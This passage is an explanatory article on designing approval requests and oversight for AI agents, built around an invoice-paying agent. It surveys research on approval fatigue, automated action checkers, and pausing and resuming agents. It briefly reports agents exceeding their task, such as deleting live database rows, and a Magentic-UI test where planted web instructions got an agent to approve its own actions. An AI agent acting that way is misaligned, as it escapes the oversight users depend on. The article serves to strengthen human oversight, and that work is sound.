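> The new number comes from the invoice [open], which arrived yesterday from Harlow's usual email address. Someone with access to that mailbox could have sent it. Nobody has called Harlow yet.
>
> Please call Harlow by 4:30 p.m. on the number in our records [show], not the one on the invoice. Then choose:
>
> - Harlow confirmed the change, and I have updated the record. I spoke to: ____
> - Harlow denied the change. Hold the payment and alert the finance manager.
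> - I couldn't reach Harlow. Hold the payment until tomorrow.
>
> If you don't answer by 5 p.m., this payment will wait and the others will go out. The invoice is due in nine days.

The better request states the decision in its first sentence. In the poor request, "OK to proceed?" might refer to the payment, the new bank details or both. It also opens with a check that has little to do with the risk. A fraudulent copy of a real invoice with only the account number changed would pass that check, but the word "verified" makes the whole payment sound safe.

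The request then gives the exact action and its *arguments*, the specific values that the agent or the payment software will use. In this case, they are the amount, the account and the time. The reviewer needs both account numbers to see what has changed. Hossain and colleagues recommend taking such values from the software's own records rather than the agent's description, and repeating the check if any value changes after the review.

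"Payment information has been updated" describes a change in a database, but the reviewer needs to know that $20,000 will leave the company today and that later payments will go to the same place. The reviewer also needs to know whether anyone can undo this, and people shouldn't assume that they can repair the damage later. Among the incidents where Zhong and colleagues could tell how repairable the file damage was, 40% of it was at least partly permanent and only 31% was easy to repair.

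The request includes the source of its evidence, so the reviewer can see that only one email supports the new account number. It also includes what is uncertain. Without the line about the mailbox, a reader might take the familiar address as proof. Hossain and colleagues' monitor similarly reports "unknown" as a separate result, so missing evidence is never mistaken for a passed check.

Microsoft's security engineers arrived at a similar list more than a decade ago. According to The Register (2012), a company committee had written 24 pages of guidance on security warnings, with 68 items of advice. Reeder, Kowalczyk and Shostack pointed out in *Helping Engineers Design NEAT Security Warnings* that software engineers can spend only a small fraction of their time on such matters. Microsoft's shorter checklist, SPRUCE, stands for source, process, risk, unique knowledge, choices and evidence.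 Unique knowledge, which is easy to forget, is what the user knows and the software doesn't. Here, the person can get it by phoning the supplier.

The poor request offers few alternatives and doesn't explain them, so the person can't tell whether "No" would hold the payment, reject the invoice or stop the whole run. In the better request, each option includes what will happen next. The better request also leaves out the "don't ask again" button, because applying one answer to all later requests would be dangerous here.

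The deadline includes a time of day and a reason, and it leaves time for the telephone call. The reviewer can see from the last line what happens if nobody answers. Holding the payment is a safe default because the invoice isn't due for nine days, and a fraudulent payment won't go through just because the reviewer is out of the office. If waiting would incur a late fee, the request should include the amount.

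Most requests can be much shorter. The designer should consider every part but leave out any that the reviewer can take for granted. For example, a request about which account code to use for an $85 freight charge can leave out the paragraph on the consequences of the choice.

### Choosing the form of the answer

The bank details request offers three options, but the person's main work is to make a telephone call and change a record that the agent has no tool to edit. This makes the request a *takeover*, in which a person does part of the task. Other decisions need other kinds of answers.

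| Form | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | The request specifies one action completely, and "no" has a clear result | Send this email disputing a charge? |
| Choice among options | The agent can list the plausible answers | Does "Q3" mean July–September or October–December? |
| Edited value | The agent has a good draft, but one detail may be wrong | Account code: 5210 |
| Free text | The agent can't predict the possible answers | What did you agree with the supplier about the damaged goods? |
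| Takeover | The task needs a person's authority, identity or contacts | Confirm and record new bank details |

Choosing an answer is often easier than producing one. In *Choose, Don't Label* (2026), 18 people answered questions to help software identify the program they wanted. They answered multiple-choice questions more accurately than questions about what the program should output for a given input, and both kinds took about the same time. The study was small, and its questions were more technical than those a clerk would answer.

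A list of options leaves out whatever its writer didn't think of. In *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours* (2025), a study of gathering requirements from clients, participants rated a system that took free text as more dependable than one that offered choices. These ratings reflect participants' opinions of the system and don't measure the answers it collected. A sensible compromise is to offer the likely options and a "something else" field, where a clerk could reply, for example, that the costs belong in two different quarters.

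Refusing should take no more effort than approving. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check an AI system's readings of emissions figures in company reports. When people had to correct the errors they flagged, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. Financial incentives had no consistent effect. If the invoice agent requires a written reason for every "no", some clerks will click "yes" to avoid writing one. In the bank details request, the risky answer takes more work, because only someone who confirms the change has to enter a name.

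Some prompts also let the person save an answer for future cases. The Codex prompt described earlier included an option to stop asking about the editing command, which can also change other files. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) describes cases from mid-2026 where such settings gave people less control than they seemed to. Claude's chat application let users mark an action as "Needs approval", but it sometimes approved the action itself without notifying them, as when it created an email draft. The paper also reports finding no way within the desktop agent Claude Cowork to withdraw a session's access to a folder. A button that saves an answer should state which cases it covers, how long it lasts and where to cancel it.

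Answering an AI's questions can also make people review its work less carefully. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 180 people received an AI assistant's recommendations on everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. Half of them first answered two clarification questions per decision. Each question had two options and gave a benefit and a downside of each. The people who answered questions spent less time reviewing a recommendation (55 seconds on average, compared with 81) and accepted more recommendations unchanged (60%, compared with 46%).

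Some of that extra acceptance was reasonable, since the recommendations followed the preferences people had just given. But people who had answered questions also accepted 52% of recommendations that broke one of their stated requirements, compared with 39% in the other group. They were more likely to accept an error on a topic they had answered a question about (60%) than an error on another topic (43%). For example, someone might choose to install a lock themselves and be recommended a model that they could install but that would arrive a week too late.

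Zheng and colleagues suggest that this kind of exchange makes people feel understood, even though it doesn't show that the rest of the answer is right. The two groups reported similar general trust in the assistant, so a survey about trust would not have revealed the effect. If the clerk tells the invoice agent that "Q3" means October to December, the clerk may later check the bookings for that quarter less closely. The agent should display the clerk's other instructions beside those bookings so that the clerk can check the bookings against them.

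### Whether to recommend an answer

A recommendation can save a reviewer a lot of time, and the agent may have read far more of the records than the reviewer has. But a recommendation can also change how much evidence the reviewer requires before saying yes. Benk and Miller (2026) measured this effect in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* by asking 290 members of the public to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no AI help. Some received a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, either alone or with an explanation or tools for exploring alternatives. Others could explore the AI system's evidence but got no recommendation.

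Overall accuracy was about the same in every group. People who received only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds per decision, and those who explored the evidence without one took 48.5. The groups differed in the *decision criterion*, *c*, a measure of how much evidence a person needs before saying yes:

*c* = −½ × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

*H* is the share of real themes that the person accepts, *F* is the share of false themes they accept, and *Z* converts each share into standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution. Suppose one person accepts 70% of the real themes and 30% of the false ones, which gives a criterion of 0. Another accepts 80% and 42%, which gives a criterion of about −0.32 because they say yes more readily. If half the themes are real, the two people are right almost equally often (70% and 69% of the time).

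Recommendations shifted people in that direction. The criterion was 0.19 lower for people who got a plain recommendation than for people who had no help, and 0.34 lower for those who also got an explanation. It was not significantly different for people who explored the evidence alone. So explaining a recommendation doesn't necessarily make people more critical of it, although a short reason did in one of the earlier experiments on agent transparency.

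A small shift towards answering "yes" (a lower criterion) did no measurable harm in a word puzzle, where both kinds of mistake matter equally. The same shift would be expensive when a person is asked to approve changed bank details, because a wrong "yes" could lose $20,000, while a wrong "no" delays a payment by a day.

Recommendations influence experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. With the AI estimate, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a 10-second countdown. The AI estimate had nearly as much weight in their final answers as their own earlier judgment, 0.44 compared with 0.55. Under the countdown,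 the weights were closer, at 0.48 and 0.50.

In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (about 7%), the professionals followed the AI system from the correct side of a 25% cut-off to the wrong side. In 29, they moved from the wrong side to the correct one. Nobody repeated the task without help, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between two estimates of the same image. Still, a tool that improves results on average can cause mistakes that its users wouldn't have made alone.

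It is unclear how much expertise protects people from relying too much on AI. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, more experienced professionals relied less on the AI system. Benk and Miller found that knowledge of the task made people better at telling real themes from false ones but didn't change how readily they accepted a theme as real. A company shouldn't assume that a senior reviewer is immune.

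Recommendations make the most sense when the reviewer can check them quickly and a mistake is easy to correct. For a missing account code, the invoice agent could write: "Suggested: 5210 (freight), used on this supplier's last six invoices. Also possible: 5040 (packaging), because the delivery included pallets." The clerk can confirm or change this in a few seconds. For the new bank account, the agent should present the evidence without a recommendation, because someone still has to make the telephone call that would settle the question. It should also send the request hours before the deadline, since people in a hurry give more weight to a machine's output.

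## Keeping approval from becoming a reflex

A clear request doesn't help if a reviewer with approval fatigue accepts it without reading. The largest measurements of how people answer permission prompts come from Claude Code, where a programmer may face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a plan contains more to disagree with. The difference therefore doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts.

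Users' settings are better evidence that people want the prompts to go away. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were broad, such as allowing any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Zhong and colleagues, who studied agents that damaged files, also report that some users approved everything automatically because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

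### The planted command

Anthropic also ran an experiment, hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

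The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if something went wrong. Some may have assumed, correctly, that the test environment was safe. Programmers protecting their own work might do better, although people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the others, for example by clicking faster, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop.

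Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The 89% figure also doesn't count false alarms, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Still, the gap is so large that if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss about 59% of them.

### What happens in 1,000 prompts

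Suppose an agent sends 1,000 permission prompts and five of them are for dangerous commands. The table applies the rates from the experiment.

| Who decides | Dangerous commands stopped | Dangerous commands that run, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 4.75 |
| Testers on average | 13.6% | 4.3 |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | 4.15 |
| Automated check | 89% | 0.55 |

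Fresh reviewers missed roughly five in six dangerous commands, so about four of the five would still run even if a company eliminated fatigue completely, perhaps by giving each reviewer just a few prompts. Cutting the 1,000 prompts to 50 would save a lot of time, but it would make the work safer only if people also examined the remaining 50 differently.

The experiment doesn't show why fresh reviewers missed so much. One likely reason is that approving is almost always right. With five dangerous commands in 1,000, someone who approves every prompt without reading it is right 99.5% of the time and rarely gets feedback that would change the habit. Another likely reason is that a prompt may leave out information the reviewer needs to recognize the danger, a problem that better writing can partly fix.

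In Yan's study, people who saw only 10 prompts after automatic screening were no stricter about actions outside the task than people who answered all 18. The sessions were too short to cause much fatigue, but the result also suggests that showing fewer prompts isn't enough to make people stricter.

### What practitioners report

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer when asked how they handle permission requests: 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

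The respondents were probably less careful than these figures suggest, since people don't always notice or admit that they have stopped reading. They were also volunteers, many of them recruited through professional contacts and social media. But the interviews show how people get into the habit of approving without reading. One person complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using a faster tool. Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing enough similar requests. A third said they had three hours to deliver some work and didn't read anything.

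In the survey, 76.6% of practitioners said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is sensible, but it works only if dangerous requests look dangerous. About a third of respondents check which file a request names, and a quarter focus on the command or title. Someone who checks only those details would approve a routine-looking command that runs a harmful script.

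Salerno and colleagues warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a preference, because the user may be tired or facing a deadline. If the accounts clerk approves 40 freight payments in a row, the invoice software shouldn't assume that the clerk wants it to approve the next 40. Yan suggests using such patterns to propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm. The software can follow both recommendations if it proposes the rule when the clerk is less busy, rather than in the forty-first approval prompt.

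A refusal can be ambiguous too. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, if the clerk refuses to pay a supplier's new account, they could mean "don't use this account" or "don't pay this supplier at all until I've checked".

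### Sending fewer and better-chosen requests

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to show how asking too often could make an agent less safe. A language model, or a fixed rule in clear cases, gave each of 125 coding actions a risk score, and the software sent every action above a chosen threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's chance of judging a dangerous action correctly was:

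*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

Here ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has already handled and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer's chance of making a correct decision starts at 100% and falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%.

When the software sent this reviewer every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. At the best threshold, it sent 64% of the actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. For a reviewer with a capacity of 50, the best threshold reduced the share of dangerous actions that got through from 39% to 22%.

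Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue and isn't a finding about real people. The simulation also starts with a perfect reviewer, whereas Anthropic's fresh testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands. Reviewers like them would stop no more than about 17% at any threshold, because every dangerous action would either skip review or go to someone who usually misses it. Saving people's attention helps most when they are already good at the decision.

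The invoice agent's designer should therefore keep the requests where the clerk can contribute something, such as what "Q3" means or what a supplier agreed to by phone. Asking the clerk to confirm that two identical numbers match mostly trains them to click out of habit. For actions that are easy to reverse, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. The user then doesn't have to click to approve, but the countdown protects only someone who is watching, so it would suit a change of account code better than a payment.

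### Screening routine actions automatically

Ordinary software, rather than a second AI model, does much of the screening in Claude Code's auto mode. According to an earlier Anthropic article, this software lets the agent use read-only tools and edit files inside the project folder. Other actions, such as shell commands, go to a language model that checks them before they run. The model first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, and if it flags an action, it checks again and reasons through the case.

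The second look blocks far fewer harmless actions but lets more dangerous ones through. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, it cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases where an agent had gone too far, the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The sample of 52 is small, but it consists of mistakes agents made in real use, so 17% may be a better guide to everyday misses than the result with planted commands.

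In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A check on the invoice agent could make the same mistake by treating "pay everything due this week" as permission to pay an unfamiliar account. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the checking model's input so that the agent can't persuade it to allow an action.

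OpenAI has built a similar system for its programming agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 ran in a *sandbox*, a restricted area that limits which files the agent can change and blocks its access to the network. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. A separate agent reviewed them instead, approving 713 and refusing seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask.

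The reviewing agent caught 90.3% of artificial test cases where an agent was overeager, close to Anthropic's 89%, though both companies were evaluating their own products. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the system is not a guarantee and never reviews what happens inside the sandbox.

Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session. It found serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have picked manual approval for riskier work, so the difference in mode may not explain the whole gap.

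How the software responds to a problem matters as much as how well it detects one. In the experiment, the testers approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands that the automated check blocked. If the check had shown an ordinary prompt instead of blocking each command, and the testers had answered the same way, they would have stopped only 137 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Having the testers review the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through would have added little, because they stopped six of them.

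A rare prompt with a specific warning might get more attention than the testers gave theirs. Blocked commands would also be dangerous far more often than the commands in ordinary prompts. If the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the 995 harmless commands in the earlier example, it would block about four of them, along with four or five dangerous ones. A reviewer who knew that about half of all blocked commands were dangerous would have a reason to read them. But nobody has shown that such prompts work, so it is safer to block the action and let the agent look for another way.

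Auto mode does this, and it returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The invoice software could likewise hold any payment to a changed account until an authorized person records the result of a phone call, and the clerk wouldn't see a "continue anyway" button. Routine payments already follow fixed rules, so a model wouldn't need to check them.

### Reviewing related actions together

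Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work before showing the changes. In their survey of agent products and research, Wang and colleagues mention IsolateGPT, a research system that bundles related actions into one decision to reduce prompts while still showing each action.

Batching reduces the number of decisions, so a clerk who reviews 400 payments in groups of 40 makes ten approvals instead of 400. It is much less clear that people find more mistakes this way. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more with larger pieces of work, but this may not apply to a batch of payments, which is mostly a list of numbers rather than a description of an approach.

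The display can at least make careless approval less likely. It could start with the payments that differ most from a supplier's usual amount, and let the clerk remove one payment without rejecting the rest.

### Making the reviewer think first

Designers can also slow the reviewer down. A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts a quick judgment at the moment of decision and makes the person think. The idea was developed in medicine, where examples include checklists and a pause before settling on a diagnosis.

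Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an experiment with 199 people recruited online, reported in *To Trust or to Think*. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor. Some had no help, while others received suggestions from a simulated AI system that identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

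The simple designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one version also showed a warning when the AI system was unsure. In the forcing designs, people had to decide for themselves before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The table covers only the meals where the AI system picked the wrong ingredient.

| Design | Chose the right ingredient | Followed the AI system's mistake | Made a different mistake |
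|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 49% | – | – |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 48% | 26% |

When the AI system was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, but people still did much worse than those who had never seen the bad suggestion. Across all the meals, including those where the AI system was right, forcing made no real difference. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing, 56% with AI help but no forcing, and 42% with no AI help. This suggests that forcing also made people slightly less likely to follow good advice. None of the three forcing designs was clearly better than the others.

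Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI system was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose its approval screen by user satisfaction could therefore end up with one of the less safe designs. People who enjoy demanding mental work gained more from forcing, and they were also the ones who clearly liked it less.

Choosing ingredients isn't much like approving an agent's commands, and the AI system was wrong on one meal in four, rather than one prompt in 200. A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 prompts would also add up to more than eight hours, which would be hard to tolerate. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially.

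For the invoice agent, those would be cases like the changed bank details. Asking the reviewer to call the supplier and record who confirmed the change is a forcing step that also produces new evidence. Mitchell and colleagues propose asking questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" at important moments. These might help the first few times, but a tired reviewer can type "n/a" as automatically as they click "approve".

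### Whether oversight wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues go further than the evidence on fatigue. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents gradually weakens the abilities it requires. They reason that someone has to pay attention while an agent works, because agents make mistakes that nobody can predict from testing or reliably find in the finished output. That person needs concentration, knowledge of the task and an understanding of what the agent is doing. But the agent now does the work that used to maintain those abilities, and the person mostly approves it.

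They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval, so a tired reviewer's quick "yes" counts as success. Even if no developer intends it, training could then favor confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve without thinking, which would make the next reviewer even less careful.

The first part of the argument has reasonable support. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with people losing attention during a session, though it isn't evidence about any lasting loss of skill. The feedback loop is plausible but is still a hypothesis.

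Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that people only have to evaluate a search engine's results, but have to authorize an agent's actions as it works. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. This may be too pessimistic, because experienced Claude Code users approve more automatically but also interrupt more often, which could be a form of adaptation.

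Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs are necessary, but reject another objection, that these will solve the problem. They point out that a person needs attention and skill to use them, and that no screen can fix a reviewer's exhaustion or poor understanding of the work. This is their most convincing reply. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

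The last objection is that people won't need to oversee AI systems once those systems reliably do what their users want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that systems are this reliable, that current rules require oversight anyway, and that training systems on tired people's approvals could make the problem worse.

Anthropic and OpenAI respond to the same weakness differently, reasoning that if people approve nearly everything, an automated check should make most of these decisions. For routine commands, the evidence supports their approach. A check that stops 89% of clearly dangerous commands is much better than a person who stops 14%, and fatigue doesn't affect it. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks, as a supplement to human review, so they and the companies disagree mainly about how many decisions to leave to people and how to keep people capable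 of making them.

Automated checks don't settle that. They can't grant authority the company has given to someone else, or find out what a supplier would say on the phone. They also leave people with the unusual cases and less practice at handling them, as Bainbridge warned about industrial plants. When auto mode stops after three blocks in a row, the user, who may not have been paying attention for an hour, faces a problem that the agent and the check couldn't resolve. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its earlier article described auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review". But Anthropic's experiment suggests that careful review is rare unless someone arranges for it.

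To keep approval from becoming a reflex, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They also recommend dropping targets that reward volume and assigning approvals to people who don't benefit from them. Most of these measures come from research on other kinds of automation, and their effect on people supervising agents is largely untested. A company could test its own reviewers by planting errors in the work they check.

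In the accounts office, software could pay the routine invoices and hold the doubtful ones, leaving the clerk with a handful of requests a day. The clerk could also spend an hour or two each month matching a small batch of invoices by hand, so that they still know what a normal invoice from each major supplier looks like when the agent flags a strange one.

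## Showing, pausing and handing over work in progress

Once software pays the routine invoices, the clerk has no reason to watch it run. They check it now and then, or come back after an hour because a request has arrived. By then they have missed most of what happened, and the full trace may be thousands of lines long.

### What to show someone who looks in

A status view should give the goal as the agent understands it, the stage it has reached, what has changed since the person last looked, what the agent has assumed, what is blocked, and the next step that nobody can undo. For the invoice run, it might look like this:

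> Paying 400 supplier invoices (updated 2:10 p.m.)
>
> - Goal: match each invoice to its purchase order, book the costs to October–December and pay what is due.
> - Stage: all 400 matched, 260 booked, no payments sent.
> - Since you looked at 1:05 p.m.: 140 more invoices booked. The finance manager approved one payment above the limit.
> - Assumed: six freight charges belong to account 5210, as they did last month. [Change]
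> - Waiting: Harlow Packaging, $20,000. Tom in purchasing needs to confirm the new bank details by 4:30 p.m. Otherwise this payment stays on hold.
> - Can't be undone: 180 other payments, $214,300 in total, go out at 5 p.m. [Review] [Hold]

The goal line is useful even though the clerk set the goal, because an agent that condenses a long conversation can lose an early instruction, and this line may be the first place where the clerk notices. The counts should come from the action log and the payment times from the payment software. The agent should write only its understanding of the goal and its assumptions, which no other source can supply.

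*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegated work goes wrong, recommends organizing an agent's actions by goals and sub-goals instead of in time order, and presenting updates as places where the user can step in. The "Change" button lets the clerk step in this way, correcting the assumption about the freight charges once so that the agent applies the correction to all six. The study based its recommendations on users' accounts of failures and did not test such a display.

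### Magentic-UI

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source research prototype from Microsoft that is an unusually complete attempt to put these ideas into practice. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, assigns work to other agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. It can also assign steps to the user, whom it treats as another member of the team.

The user and the Orchestrator first agree on a plan, a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps, ask for a new plan or accept the current one, and nothing runs until they accept. During the work, the left half of the screen shows the agent's updates, grouped by plan step, and the right half shows the browser that the agent is controlling. Finished steps collapse to save space. The user can pause the run at any time or take control immediately by clicking in the browser.

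To determine when the agent needs approval, the developer labels each type of action as always, never or possibly irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's consent, and scrolling never does. A click may or may not be irreversible, so a language model judges whether to ask. The user can run several tasks at once, and a red dot marks any task that needs input.

The researchers tested Magentic-UI on 162 difficult research questions, with a language model playing the user. The system answered 30.3% correctly on its own and 51.9% with a simulated user who had notes on how to solve each question. It asked for help in only 10% of the tasks, but the simulated user also supplied an answer whenever Magentic-UI produced none, which happened in 18% of the tasks. Because the notes often contained the solution, much of the 22-point gain may have come from the user answering the question. With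 a simulated user that had no notes but ran on a stronger model, the system answered 42.6% correctly.

Twelve people also spent an hour each with the system, running three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and working out whether an annual aquarium pass would save money. They generally found it easy to use. Most edited the plan before the work began, usually to add a preference. Four wanted a third option when the system asked them to approve or refuse an action, and four wanted to change a completed step and rerun the work from there. Half thought the system shouldn't ask before putting an item in a shopping cart.

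When returning to a task, four participants could easily tell what state it was in, while two struggled. One of the two said it was hard to go back after missing a moment. Two participants suggested adding a summary of where each task stood. Magentic-UI has a progress bar, but it counts completed plan steps, and the typical plan had only two steps in three of the four sets of test tasks, so the bar can show little about progress through an hour's work.

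Some participants noticed a problem and let it pass. One saw that the agent was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website, remarked that this defeated the point, and trusted the result anyway. This may have been reasonable with so little at stake, but it shows that showing people a mistake doesn't guarantee they will correct it.

### Preventing problems and correcting them

A larger experiment found a similar gap between seeing a problem and correcting it. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four oversight strategies, which differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person was involved. The strategy affected how often people encountered a problematic action more reliably than whether they could correct one once it was visible.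 Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but their supervisors were not correspondingly better at stepping in during the run.

Participants rated no strategy best on every measure. Interviews and comments suggested that people stepped in when they could recognize that a risky moment needed their judgment, and that having the controls wasn't enough. With 48 people spread over four strategies, the experiment could have missed moderate differences in how well people corrected mistakes.

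Plan approval is worth having because it prevents some problems, but the designer shouldn't expect it to make the clerk a better monitor afterwards. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that approving a high-level plan can't catch a wrong value in a later action. The software therefore still has to stop before it pays Harlow's new account.

### What has to happen during a pause

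*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* observes that the major agent platforms have converged on the same basic logic: the agent pauses before a consequential action, gives a person structured information, and resumes only after an explicit decision that the software records. In practice, a reliable pause takes seven steps:

1. Save the state. The software stores what the agent has done and what it was about to do, so that a long wait or a restart loses nothing.
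2. Send a structured request, with separate fields for the amount, the account and the possible answers, so that software can check the reply.
3. Route the request to someone with the authority to decide.
4. Bind the approval to the exact action. A "yes" to paying $20,000 into the account ending in 9032 covers nothing else.
5. Recheck any conditions that may have changed during the wait.
6. Resume once, even if the reviewer clicks twice or the network delivers the answer twice.
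7. Record who decided, what they saw, what they chose and when.

Routing often gets the least attention. In Microsoft's prerelease guidance on computer-using agents, requests go to the supervisor named in the settings. That works when one person can make every decision, but the invoice run needs at least three people, so the designer has to assign each kind of request to a named person or role.

Binding is partly a security measure. Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, describes a tool that pauses to ask whether it may delete three files. The user's software holds a note of where the tool stopped. If the note is unprotected, an attacker can mark the confirmation step as complete and substitute a different file, which the tool will then delete as if the user had agreed. A digital signature on the note lets the tool detect the change.

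The agent must also be unable to approve its own requests. When Mozannar and colleagues switched off Magentic-UI's protections in a development version, instructions planted on a web page got the agent to log in to its own interface and approve its own actions. With the normal protections on, none of their 24 attack scenarios succeeded.

*EnvOS* (2026), which tests agents on tasks where the facts change during the work, supports rechecking those facts before an agent commits. In one set of ten tasks, new information silently replaced a record that Claude Opus 5 was relying on. The agent failed all ten when it wasn't shown the record again before committing, and succeeded in all ten when the final review page displayed the current record. The sample is small, but rechecking takes little effort. Before the invoice software releases a payment that someone approved at 11 a.m., it should fetch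 the invoice, the supplier record and the payment history again. If Harlow has withdrawn the invoice since then, or another clerk has already paid it, the approval no longer applies.

The record of the decision is for the clerk and for others, such as suppliers and colleagues, who may be affected by a payment without having seen the request. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) therefore recommends recording who authorized, configured, executed and validated an action, and who could repair it.

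### How current tools handle a pause

Designers rarely need to build all this from scratch. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools, and its term for a tool's question to the user is *elicitation*. *Agent2Agent* (A2A) is a standard for passing tasks between agents. LangGraph is a toolkit for programming agents as a series of steps. Apache Airflow schedules data-processing jobs, some of which now include an agent whose output a person reviews.

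| Tool | At the pause | To resume |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | The tool ends its reply early, with a question and usually a note of where it stopped | The user's application repeats the original call and adds the answer and the note |
| A2A | The task enters the "input-required" state | The requesting side sends a new message with the same task identifier |
| LangGraph | The "interrupt" function saves the state and passes the question to the surrounding program | The program supplies the answer, and the interrupted step starts again from its beginning |
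| Airflow | The task enters the "awaiting_input" state and frees its computing slot | The reviewer's answer schedules a new run of the task |

Under the Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) rules, a tool can use a form to ask for text, numbers, a yes or no, or a choice from a list. It must not use one to ask for passwords or payment credentials, which the user enters on a separate web page. The reply is "accept", "decline" or "cancel", where "cancel" means that the user closed the window without choosing. A tool that treats "cancel" as a refusal would reject a new account because someone pressed Escape by mistake. The rules also encourage applications to fill in default answers. This helps with an account code but is dangerous for a confirmation, so a request to approve a payment should start with nothing selected.

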